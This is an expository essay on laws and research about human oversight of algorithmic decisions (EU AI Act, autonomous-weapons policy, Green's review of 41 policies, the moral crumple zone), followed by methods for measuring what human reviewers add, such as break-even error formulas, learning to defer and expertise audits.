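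The Act's oversight rules reflect a view of what AI needed in 2021, when the Commission proposed them, but they will begin to bind companies more than six years later. This is less of a problem than it might be, because Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks and autonomy and does not specify which tasks machines do badly.

### "Appropriate" judgment over weapons

The US Department of Defense chose much looser wording. Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats later told other governments that the right level could differ between weapons, or between functions of the same weapon, and that judgment did not have to mean manual control.

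There is a good case for this flexibility. A ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, and a sailor who had to approve each shot would be too slow. The captain exercises judgment earlier, in deciding when to switch the gun to automatic. Before a planned strike on a building, people have time to examine the target. One phrase can cover both situations, but its breadth also makes it hard to tell when somebody has broken the rule.

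International talks on autonomous weapons use a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that agents built on language models could leave that phrase with very little meaning. She imagines a commander who thinks there is a hostage on one of several trucks and asks an agent to find out which. The agent decides which sensors to use, which reports to rely on and when it has enough evidence. It might choose one truck because three cameras picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing. The commander still approves the next step, but the agent has already done most of the interpretation, and Davidovic thinks that judgment exercised so late cannot do what people need it to do.

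She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence or manage a battle where lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future, though she considers a ban unrealistic. Her argument is conceptual, and she acknowledges that nobody outside the military knows how far such uses have gone. It would apply even if the agent usually picked the right truck, because the commander would still be approving a conclusion without having weighed the evidence. An inspector would have little basis for objecting under a rule that requires only an "appropriate" level of judgment.

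### Occupations that claim the task

Occupations create duties too, sometimes long before any legislature does. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott described how they do it. An occupation claims "jurisdiction" over a kind of problem, meaning the right to diagnose it, reason about it and treat it. Doctors have done this with illness, and accountants with company books.

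The reasoning between diagnosis and treatment, which Abbott called inference, protects a profession's claim to a task. If anyone can get from the diagnosis to the treatment by following a chart, a cheaper occupation can take over the task. But if the reasoning is too obscure for outsiders to see it work, they may stop believing in it. A profession therefore has an interest in describing its work as a matter of judgment. That description may still be true, and the profession's members often know the work best. But when a legislator asks them which tasks need a human, they will probably give a long list.

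Professions make their claims at work, in public and in law, and Abbott noted that practice at work changes fastest. On a busy ward, nurses do things that the formal rules reserve for doctors, and everyone there knows it. The legal claim can survive for decades after the practice has changed. Similarly, former Cigna employees said that doctors there signed denials that an algorithm had already picked out.

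Abbott also described settlements in which one group does the work and another keeps control of it, as when technicians work under a doctor's supervision. Human oversight of AI can be a similar settlement, in which the machine takes over the reading or sorting and the profession keeps the right to approve the result. This appeals to a profession even if its approval doesn't improve accuracy, because it preserves the profession's legal claim and the income that goes with it.

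### Green's review of 41 policies

The most systematic study of such rules in government is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), which sorts 41 policies by what they require of the human. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Others emphasize that officials may depart from the algorithm, or require the human's input to be "meaningful".

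Green found that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, since they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they override it. Green also found that, by assuming people can provide this oversight, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt. The agency and the company that sold the software can then blame the official who made the final decision.

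The second flaw is more troubling because it means a useless check can be worse than none. An agency might not adopt an algorithm that it had to defend on its record alone, but adding a human reviewer makes the same algorithm look acceptable.

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which works in two stages. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because at present an agency can assert that its reviewers will catch errors, and critics have to show that they don't.

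Green reviewed what officials wrote, but did not check how many errors reviewers caught under each policy. His evidence about human performance came from studies of other systems, mostly from before language models. Those studies could not rule out that some officials do well, particularly those with facts the algorithm lacks. His proposal would at least require an agency to find out whether its own officials do.

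Other scholars have mostly accepted the evidence and disputed the remedy. The legal scholar Johann Laux agrees that overseers are unreliable, but proposes building distrust into the oversight, so that others check the overseers as democracies check their officials. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price replied in effect that correcting errors is only one of the jobs a human may be there to do. A human who catches no errors may still be useful if the job was to hear a complaint. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they ask lawmakers to state which job they have in mind, and then to give the person what that job needs.

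Lawmakers still favor human review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (May 2026), Spatola wrote that keeping a human in the loop was quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy, from a White House framework to state bills. Some of those bills also call for impact assessments and agency oversight structures, which is a little closer to what Green wanted.

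### What an overseer needs

If a duty is supposed to reduce errors, the person who has it must be in a position to reduce them. A group led by the philosopher Sarah Sterz set out four conditions for this in 2024, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes them. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over their own conduct (so they can't be exhausted or drunk), and the motivation to do the job properly.

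Sterz's group treats all four conditions as necessary, so the list is a useful test. Cigna's doctors had the formal power to refuse a denial, but they had too little time to know whether it was right, and a dashboard that scored them on speed gave them little reason to find out. More training or a better override button would have helped very little.

Faas and colleagues then ran four workshops in which small groups with a background in computer science or psychology checked the marks that a language model had given to student tests. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for points the AI had wrongly awarded, using what they had learned about its weaknesses, or to concentrate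 on borderline cases.

The workshops were small and recorded how participants felt about the work, not how many wrong marks they found. A person might dislike checking everything and still catch more errors that way. But the complaint is informative because nobody had told participants to check every answer. People given an oversight duty without further instructions may well fall back on doing their old job, only faster.

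*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), by 20 researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, has since proposed a broader framework. It defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. First, the human can take over when the system fails. Second, the human can detect the system's errors and decide whether to override it. The third is complementarity, which the researchers call synergy. The human steps in when the system is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, so that the two together outperform either alone.

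Gaube and colleagues' definition is harder to satisfy than Article 14. A hospital that had trained its staff and installed a stop button might comply with the Act, but its oversight would be ineffective by their standard if patients came to just as much harm. They also want organizations to spread oversight over several people. In their example, a radiologist using an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans shares oversight with a senior radiologist, who audits diagnoses, and a safety officer, who watches for gradual changes in the tool's performance. The last two can lead the hospital to retrain or withdraw the tool, which would help every later patient.

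The framework has not been shown to reduce harm through such arrangements, and Gaube and colleagues list how to evaluate oversight as an open problem. But they clearly warn about the worst case, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no real ability to prevent it.

### No record of the other outcome

Beliefs about machines can change in a year, but the duties based on them usually last longer, partly because organizations seldom find out what would have happened without the human.

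A log of overrides can make a reviewer look useful even when the reviewer makes more mistakes than they correct. Suppose a benefits office uses a machine to recommend refusals, and a reviewer reverses 40 of every 1,000. The log is the same whether the reviewer saved 40 people from wrongful refusals or corrected 15 mistakes and made 25 new ones. A log with no reversals is just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is reading the files.

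Officials also have an incentive to keep the review, even if they privately doubt it. Whoever abolishes it will have to answer for the next bad refusal, whether or not a reviewer would have caught it. Keeping a useless review spends public money and delays claimants, but the expense and delays are spread over many people and don't make headlines.

Duties end when somebody can compare results with and without the person. In the United States, the pilots' union wanted three people in the cockpits of new airliners, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two could fly them safely. Airlines had been flying two-person and three-person jets for years, so the panel had a record of what happened without the third person. An agency that sends every case to a reviewer has no record of what happens without one.

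### Somebody to blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish proposed a less comfortable explanation, which she called the "moral crumple zone" in work published in 2016 and 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

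One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which pilots rarely did. They lost control of an aircraft they could have kept flying. Public accounts focused on their mistakes. Elish does not deny the mistakes, but points out that the automation had shaped both the crew's experience and the situation they had to take over.

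A later accident shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticized the company's safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company.

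The driver was at fault for neglecting the job, but the job was to sit for hours watching a car that mostly drove itself, which people do badly. Uber had put a person in the seat because it did not yet trust the car. Even if Uber had come to believe that a driver added almost nothing to safety, it would still have had a legal reason to keep one there.

Nobody has to plan this. Courts and professional regulators are used to judging people's conduct, and it is easier to ask whether a named doctor took reasonable care than to apply that test to a statistical model. An organization that wants to remove the human has to say who will be accountable instead, and until it can, its lawyers will probably advise it to leave the human in place.

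### Licenses, payment and practice

Licenses restrict tasks to named or qualified people. American rules on mammography, for example, specify who may interpret the images. When payment requires a license, removing the human can mean that nobody gets paid, even if the result would be the same. To change this, a clinic would have to persuade the regulator and the insurers, not just show that its software is accurate, and the licensed profession would have every reason to resist. Besides protecting incomes, licensing rules let a regulator stop a bad practitioner from working, and no one has an equally settled procedure for a bad model.

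Fear of losing skills is another reason to keep people at work. The most debated evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 observational study by Budzyń and co-workers, which Margondai and colleagues review, compared experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced an AI that points out possible growths. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

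That is a drop of about a fifth, but critics have given several reasons for caution. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many have adenomas. The study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they search, and a slower search finds more. It covered only 19 doctors. And neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both would be expected to fall if the doctors had got worse.

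An earlier randomized trial had also found that the same class of AI did not help doctors detect more. This makes it less obvious that doctors had come to depend on it, although a doctor who searched less carefully because the AI was searching too could do no better with it and worse without it. The study that found the fall is too weak to show that AI assistance caused it, but it is a reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly.

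Margondai and colleagues consider aviation better evidence. Pilots who fly with a lot of automation largely keep their manual skills, but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, which are the skills an overseer needs most. Tools do not always weaken skills. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

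If skills do fade, a hospital might keep doctors reading cases so that somebody can cope when the system goes down. But doctors who only approve the machine's results will slowly become worse at approving them, because approving gives them little practice at reading cases. A hospital worried about this needs its doctors to do some cases from start to finish without the machine, as pilots practice in simulators.

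### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Many people would want a human to make certain decisions even if a machine made fewer mistakes. The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined this view in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), looking mainly at decisions by the state. He considered whether a general right to a human decision could rest on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, on the need for the state to treat each case individually, or on harm to others. He concluded that none of these supports a right to a human in every case. Human officials also give poor reasons and treat people as categories. He instead proposed a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a decision from a system that meets standards a person could enforce in court.

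Huq's argument is persuasive against a single right covering every decision, but it leaves room for narrower duties. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list purposes these duties might serve. Besides correcting errors, a human may justify a decision, protect the dignity of the person it affects, answer for it, keep the system going when the machine fails, or slow the system down. They also warn against what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after an engineers' nickname for the Fitts list ("men are better at, machines are better at"). Lawmakers fall into this trap when they assume that adding a human to a machine automatically combines the strengths of both.

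Contestability is the ability to question a decision and get it changed. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that debates about oversight usually center on the professional who operates the system, and argues that the person affected by the decision needs room to understand it, question it and help reshape it. It would help that person to have someone who takes their call, listens, can look at new evidence and has the power to reverse the result. A silent reviewer who approves every refusal does nothing for them.

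An appeals duty of this kind uses time only on cases that somebody disputes. It also brings in information missing from the file, because the claimant can explain, for example, that the second income listed belongs to a former partner. It is therefore likely to improve accuracy, though the claimant would deserve a hearing even if it did not. But people who are ill, frightened or unsure of the language often don't appeal, so an agency that replaces review with appeals should still examine some refusals that nobody has challenged.

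Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision, face consequences for it and change how the next one comes out. A junior reviewer can do very little of this. The head of the agency, or the manager who chose the software and set its threshold, can do much more, so accountability is a reason to make that person sign for the whole system, publish its error rates and answer questions about individual failures. Giving the reviewer this duty creates Elish's crumple zone. A senior official may still shrug off responsibility for thousands of cases they never saw, so the duty has to come with real penalties, and with access to enough individual cases that the official cannot plead ignorance.

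If the aim is to slow decisions down, a waiting period is simpler than having a person review every case. If the danger is that a machine will cut off a thousand families' benefits overnight, a rule that no payment stops for 14 days would prevent that without asking anyone to pretend to read a thousand files. People could use those two weeks to look into the cases that seem wrong.

Beliefs about dignity impose the heaviest duties. On this view, a person who may lose their liberty or their children is owed a decision by someone who can understand what that loss means. Some opponents of autonomous weapons similarly argue that a machine should not choose whom to kill, however well it distinguishes soldiers from civilians. If this view is right, a human must decide each such case before anything happens, and an audit or appeal cannot replace that decision. The human must also actually consider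 the case, because a judge who only initials a printout does not give parents what they would get from a judge who meets them and hears them out.

Insisting on a human decision for the sake of dignity harms some people if the human is less accurate than the machine. Suppose a machine would wrongly refuse 20 of 1,000 disability claims and officials would wrongly refuse 50. Using officials would leave 30 more people without money they are entitled to, and those people might reasonably object that nobody consulted them. A benefits agency could let each claimant choose between a quick automated decision and a slower meeting with an official. A court can't offer a defendant the same choice about sentencing, because the victim and the public also have a stake, so the legislature has to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in exchange for a human hearing.

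## How to measure what a human reviewer adds

Anyone deciding whether a human hearing is worth extra mistakes needs to know how many mistakes the human adds or removes. A reviewer starts from the machine's output and changes only some of it, so that number depends on which outputs the reviewer changes and whether those were wrong. Comparing the error rates of people and machines is therefore not enough.

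### The break-even point

Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review removes e × c errors per case and adds (1 − e) × f, so it lowers the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f, which is the same as c / f > (1 − e) / e

A machine that is wrong 5% of the time makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 40% of those errors fixes 200 of them. If the reviewer also overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs, that adds 285 new errors. The total is then 585, so review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

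Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a reviewer has to be 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one just to fix as many outputs as they spoil. This reviewer is only about 13 times as likely. If the machine's error rate falls to 1%, the required ratio rises to 99. A reviewer who still caught 40% of the errors would then make the results worse overall if they overturned more than about 1 in 250 correct outputs.

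The same condition is easier to check in another form. Leaving aside overrides that swap one wrong answer for another, review lowers errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In this example, 200 of 485 are right, or 41%. A manager could estimate that share by closely checking a random sample of overrides, without knowing e, c or f.

The formula assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm. If an uncaught error did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned output, the reviewer in the example would be worth having. The formula also ignores the time that review takes. A better reviewer who overturned only 1% of correct outputs would remove a net 105 errors, but at ten minutes a case this would take nearly 1,700 hours, or 16 hours for each error avoided. Whether this is a good use of time depends on what else the reviewer could do with it.

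The formula should use the machine's error rate among the cases that the person actually reviews. Medicare's WISeR clinicians, for instance, have to review denials but not approvals. If a machine were wrong in 5% of all its decisions but in 20% of its denials, a clinician who saw only denials would need a ratio of 4 instead of 19. Choosing the right cases to review can therefore help more than finding a more accurate reviewer.

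### Which cases to give to people

The best cases to give a person are those where the person's expected loss (the chance of an error times the harm it does) is furthest below the machine's. These are not necessarily the cases that look hard. The table shows invented numbers for 1,000 cases.

| Type of case | Number | Errors if the machine decides | Errors if a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 850 | 34 (4%) | 68 (8%) |
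| Looks hard | 100 | 10 (10%) | 20 (20%) |
| Turns on off-record information | 50 | 20 (40%) | 5 (10%) |

If the machine decides every case, there are 64 errors. A manager who believes that difficult cases need human judgment might give people the 100 that look hard, which raises the total to 74 errors. If people instead take the 50 cases that depend on off-record information, meaning facts that a person can see but the machine's data lack, the total falls to 49. Giving people the cases that look hard is a misplaced duty, since it takes twice as much human work as giving them the off-record cases and leads to more errors than using the machine alone.

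Finding those 50 cases is the difficult part, because nothing in the machine's data identifies them. A benefits office could ask claimants whether the file leaves out anything important, or let front-desk staff flag a case. The office can send many ordinary cases to a person by mistake and still reduce errors overall. Each one adds only 0.04 errors on average, so it would take 375 of them to cancel out the 15 errors the office had prevented, though by then its staff would be handling 425 cases.

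Sometimes people should take the difficult cases. In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) worked out the best division of labour for an experiment in which people classified images with and without AI support. In that division, the AI handled the relatively easy images alone, people handled the difficult ones alone, and the two worked together where they performed about equally well. Difficulty can therefore be a good guide to which cases people should take, as long as somebody has checked that people do better than the machine on the difficult ones.

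It also matters whether one measures how hard a case is for people or for the machine. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) compared an image classifier's confidence with people's on ten images, and found some on which the classifier had low confidence and people had medium to high confidence. Ten images prove very little, but a manager who sorts cases by how hard they look to a person leaves out how hard they are for the machine.

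### Triage by expected error

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tried to make the whole comparison with photographs of the retina. Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels and cause blindness, and someone has to decide from the photograph whether the patient needs a specialist. Doctors got about 5.5% of these decisions wrong and the algorithm 4%. But on about 5% of the photographs, doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm. A clinic that went by the averages would give the algorithm those photographs too.

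To find such photographs in advance, the researchers trained two more neural networks, one to predict when doctors would err and the other to predict when the algorithm would. Subtracting one prediction from the other gives a triage score:

triage score = predicted human error − predicted machine error

The algorithm takes the photographs with the highest scores and doctors take the rest. This leaves the doctors fewer photographs to read, so several of them can give an opinion on each one. With the best split, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. The doctors had no information beyond the photographs, which the algorithm also had, but they still added something, partly because they made different mistakes from the algorithm and partly because the clinic could use their time better.

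A half-point gain is modest, and the algorithm is now seven years old. The study is more useful for its suggestion about where to put effort. When Raghu and colleagues ranked the photographs using the true error rates, which a clinic wouldn't have, the results were much better than when they used predicted rates. They concluded that learning to sort cases might improve results more than further small gains in diagnosis.

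The paper also covers the case where people consider a machine's error much worse than a doctor's. However much a clinic disliked machine errors, it could still leave 44% of the photographs to the algorithm, because the algorithm made no errors on them. (No errors in a test set is not a guarantee of none in practice.) Even a much simpler score, based only on how unsure the algorithm was, picked out an error-free 35%.

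### Training a machine to hand over cases

Engineers have long built classifiers that give no answer when their confidence is low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that this approach ignores who gets the case next. They give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. If it passes every such case to a doctor who detects these melanomas even less reliably, patients are worse off. The model should keep those cases despite its low confidence, and pass on more of the ones the doctor knows well.

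They called their alternative learning to defer, in which the machine learns the deferral rule from data. Training minimizes the total loss of machine and human together:

total loss = machine's loss on the cases it keeps + human's loss on the cases it passes on

The rule reduces to the older method if the human's loss is the same on every case. Madras and colleagues also thought the rule could help reduce discrimination, because a model can send the human decision-maker fewer cases from a group that the human is biased against.

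Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when all errors cost the same. The machine should defer if, given what is in its data,

chance that the expert is right ≥ chance that the machine's best answer is right

The training method treats "defer" as one more answer the machine can give, and rewards it only on past cases that the expert got right. The machine has no access to information the expert has from outside the record, but it can learn from past decisions which kinds of cases the expert tends to get right.

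They also showed that the machine with the best score on its own is not always the best one to pair with a person, so it can be a mistake to perfect the machine first and add the deferral rule later. In their example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and a simple machine can separate cases only with a straight line. If engineers train the machine alone, they fit it to both groups, and it probably separates the cases in neither. If they train it together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

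Later versions relax the assumption that experts are always available. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each person can handle in a period such as a day. A monthly limit could still leave a reviewer with 300 files on one Monday. Much of the evidence for these methods, including all of Madras and colleagues' experiments, still comes from simulated experts, so it supports the mathematics more than any conclusion about how a real reviewer would respond to a stream of deferred cases.

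### People who choose what to delegate

Professionals who use an AI tool often decide for themselves which cases to give it. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people do this well. Online workers classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each. Workers on their own got 71.7% right, and an image classifier from Google got 77.0%. Workers who could delegate photographs to the AI got 74.0%, not significantly more than those working alone. When the AI delegated to the workers instead, accuracy was 87.0%.

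The AI passed a photograph to a worker whenever the AI's estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the workers' average accuracy. This rule ignored which photographs people are good at, the same weakness that Madras and colleagues had criticized, but it worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its errors and people made different errors. Only three of the 146 worker-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone.

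The workers were willing to use the AI and delegated the photographs they felt unsure about, but on the difficult ones, how certain they felt was almost unrelated to how difficult the photograph was. Fügener and colleagues call the missing ability metaknowledge, or knowledge of what one knows. In a second experiment, the researchers told some workers to keep only the photographs they were certain about, and enforced this automatically for others. Workers then delegated about a third of the photographs instead of 13%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with enforcement, roughly what the AI achieved alone. In a later experiment, showing workers the right answer after every photograph made no measurable difference.

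These were crowd workers with no special training, and experts may know their limits better. The 87% is also partly a simulation, because the workers in that group classified every photograph and the researchers combined their answers with the AI's afterwards. Someone who received only the photographs the AI delegated might get bored or careless, or might try harder. The result held when the researchers blurred the photographs. The AI's accuracy dropped to 54% and people alone scored 48%, but an AI that delegated with a suitable threshold reached about 63%.

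An experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) seems to contradict this. Participants had a realistic idea of how many errors they had made in a logic task, and those who did better delegated less. But someone can know that they get about a quarter of the answers wrong without knowing which ones, and they would need to know that to decide which cases to delegate.

Delegation also depends on what people believe about the machine. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be correct were much more likely to hand a decision to it, especially in grammar tasks. Someone who assumes that the tasks people find hard are also the ones a machine gets wrong will therefore tend to delegate the wrong cases, even if they know their own ability perfectly. An organization that lets reviewers decide which outputs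 to check is relying on them to judge both their own ability and the machine's.

### Testing whether experts know more than the data

A person can be less accurate than a machine and still know something useful. Suppose a valuer notices damp in a house but rounds every price to the nearest $100,000. A formula based on floor area may be more accurate on average, even though it doesn't account for damp. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a similar example, in which a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that the person has a broken leg should overrule it.

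Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for such knowledge. If experts use only what is in the data, then among cases with identical data their decisions should have no connection with what happens later. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Find pairs of cases that look identical, or nearly so, in the data.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions, and then count the errors over all pairs.
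3. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare the results with the expert's real record. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled ones, the expert was probably using something outside the data.

They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. A doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard checklist, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates the risk from nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

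By simple accuracy the doctors did badly. They were right about 55% of patients, while a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 was right about 79%. But the doctors admitted 99% of the patients who needed it, and that rule would have admitted only 73%. The published rates imply roughly these results per 1,000 patients, of whom about 420 needed admission:

| Who decides | Sent home but needed care | Admitted unnecessarily |
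|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 4 | 441 |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 8 | 389 |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 113 | 93 |

The doctors do better than the last rule if wrongly sending a patient home is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission, and most patients would surely agree that it is. They do better than the more cautious rule only if wrongly sending a patient home is more than about 12 times as bad, though that figure is rough because the published rates are rounded.

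The test then showed that the doctors knew something the score did not capture. It used 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data. In 44 of those pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need care. The doctors had admitted the one who needed care in 42 of the 44. A result this lopsided would happen by chance far less than once in a thousand tries. One possible reason for the doctors' success is that they can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not part of the score.

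This is good evidence that the doctors added something, but it doesn't show how much. In the other 956 pairs, swapping the decisions would have changed nothing. The result covers only those nine facts. If the hospital began recording blood thinners, an algorithm could use them too, and part of the doctors' advantage might disappear. Alur and colleagues also acknowledge that the test doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome. Being in hospital may itself make an urgent procedure more likely, which would make the decision to admit look better than it was.

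A follow-up paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), turned the idea into a way of dividing work between algorithms and experts. Their method finds groups of cases that no algorithm of a given type can tell apart, and checks whether the expert's opinion improves predictions within each group. The organization then uses the opinion only in the groups where it helps. In their data, algorithms often beat people on average, but human judgment improved the predictions for particular cases that one could identify in advance. A hospital might use such a method to decide when to ask for a doctor's opinion, instead of asking every time or never.

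### Comparing results with and without the person

An organization that already sends some cases to people can measure what they add on those cases. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes two situations. In the easier one, the organization can still run the machine on the cases it sends to people. For example, a website that passes some posts to human moderators can record the machine's answer privately, let the moderator decide, and later compare both with the correct answer. Each case scores +1 if only the moderator was right, −1 if only the machine was right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the moderators' contribution. The moderators must not see the machine's answer before deciding, or the comparison won't measure that contribution.

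Sometimes each case has only one answer, from either the machine or the human. If a hospital's system sends patients who score 0.70 or higher to a doctor, patients at 0.69 and 0.71 are probably very similar, so any sudden jump in accuracy at the cutoff is due to the switch from machine to doctor. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It works only near the cutoff, so it can't show what a doctor would add for a patient at 0.20 or 0.95.

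Even the better method covers only the cases people received. In the invented example, a manager who gave people the 100 hard-looking cases would learn that they made ten more errors there than the machine would have, but not that the same people could have prevented 15 errors elsewhere. To find that out, the organization has to send people a random sample of the cases it normally leaves to the machine. With 50 useful cases in 1,000, a sample of 200 would contain only about ten, so the search may take several rounds.

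### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these methods require finding out which answer was right, but the decision itself often prevents this. For example, a lender that refuses a loan can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

In another invented example, a lender's reviewer overrides the machine 60 times, approving 30 applicants it had rejected and rejecting 30 it had approved. A year later, 24 of the 30 newly approved applicants have repaid, but nobody knows whether the 30 the reviewer rejected would have. The reviewer was right 54 times out of 60 if all of them would have defaulted, and only 24 times if all would have repaid, so the true share of correct overrides is between 40% and 90%. That range includes the break-even point of 50%. Counting only the visible outcomes would give a flattering 80%.

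More data of the same kind will not narrow the range. The lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the reviewer rejected and see who repays, accepting some losses. A court can't release dangerous defendants for a study, and a hospital shouldn't discharge patients at random. Sometimes the missing outcome can be found elsewhere. Alur and colleagues could see whether discharged patients came back, and a specialist other than the emergency doctor usually decided on the urgent procedure, which reduced the problem considerably.

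Deferral systems have a related limitation, because they observe human performance only on the cases they pass to a human. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that must learn from human answers that arrive late and only for those cases. If such a system started with a low estimate of its reviewers' performance and sent them nothing, it would never get the evidence to correct that estimate. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) excludes missing answers and changes in expert behavior from its analysis.

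People who oversee machines can get stuck in the same way. Qi and Wang describe a mathematical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which human supervisors may never learn whether the machine is better than they are, partly because they check its answers selectively and explore too little.

### Disputed answers and rare disasters

Raghu and colleagues judged both the doctors and the algorithm against a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussing the photograph. That is a reasonable stand-in for the truth, but if the whole panel tends to miss a certain sign of disease, a doctor who spots it will count as wrong. A few mistaken grades could matter when the measured difference is half a percentage point.

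In other tasks there may be no fact for a panel to find. Whether a post is hateful or an essay deserves a B depends partly on what one thinks the rules should be. If the "correct" answer is whatever most raters said, a reviewer with a thoughtful minority view will seem to make errors. In these cases it is better to report how often reviewers disagree and about what. Whoever sets the rules can then settle the question before anyone calculates c and f.

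Another difficulty is that catastrophic errors can be too rare to show up in an audit. If an auditor checks 3,000 outputs and finds no such errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 (at the usual 95% confidence). To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the auditor would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find none. Few organizations will do this, so their ordinary records provide almost no information about how often the errors people may fear most occur.

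Those errors can still decide whether review is worthwhile. The reviewer in the first example adds a net 850 errors per 100,000 cases. Suppose those cases also include one disaster, which the reviewer has the same 40% chance of catching. The reviewer is then worth having if the disaster is worse than about 2,100 ordinary errors. A wrongly paid invoice would never be that bad, but a wrong drug dose or missile launch could easily be. The 40% is the weak point in this calculation, because nobody can estimate it from a single disaster. Planting fake disasters among the cases would help if they resemble real ones and reviewers can't recognize them as tests.

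### Reviewers who change

Measuring a reviewer once gives a figure for that reviewer, doing that job, at that time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so the false alarm rate rose from about 17% to 28%. If a reviewer's f rose by the same proportion, from 3% to almost 5%, the results in the example at the start of this section would look much worse by late morning.

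Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that tracks the expert's recent record and sends the expert fewer cases when performance drops. It did better than ordinary learning-to-defer methods on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were simulated, though some were modelled on the accuracy of real people who had labelled images. The system's record of the expert's accuracy was also incomplete, because it covered only the cases the system had deferred.

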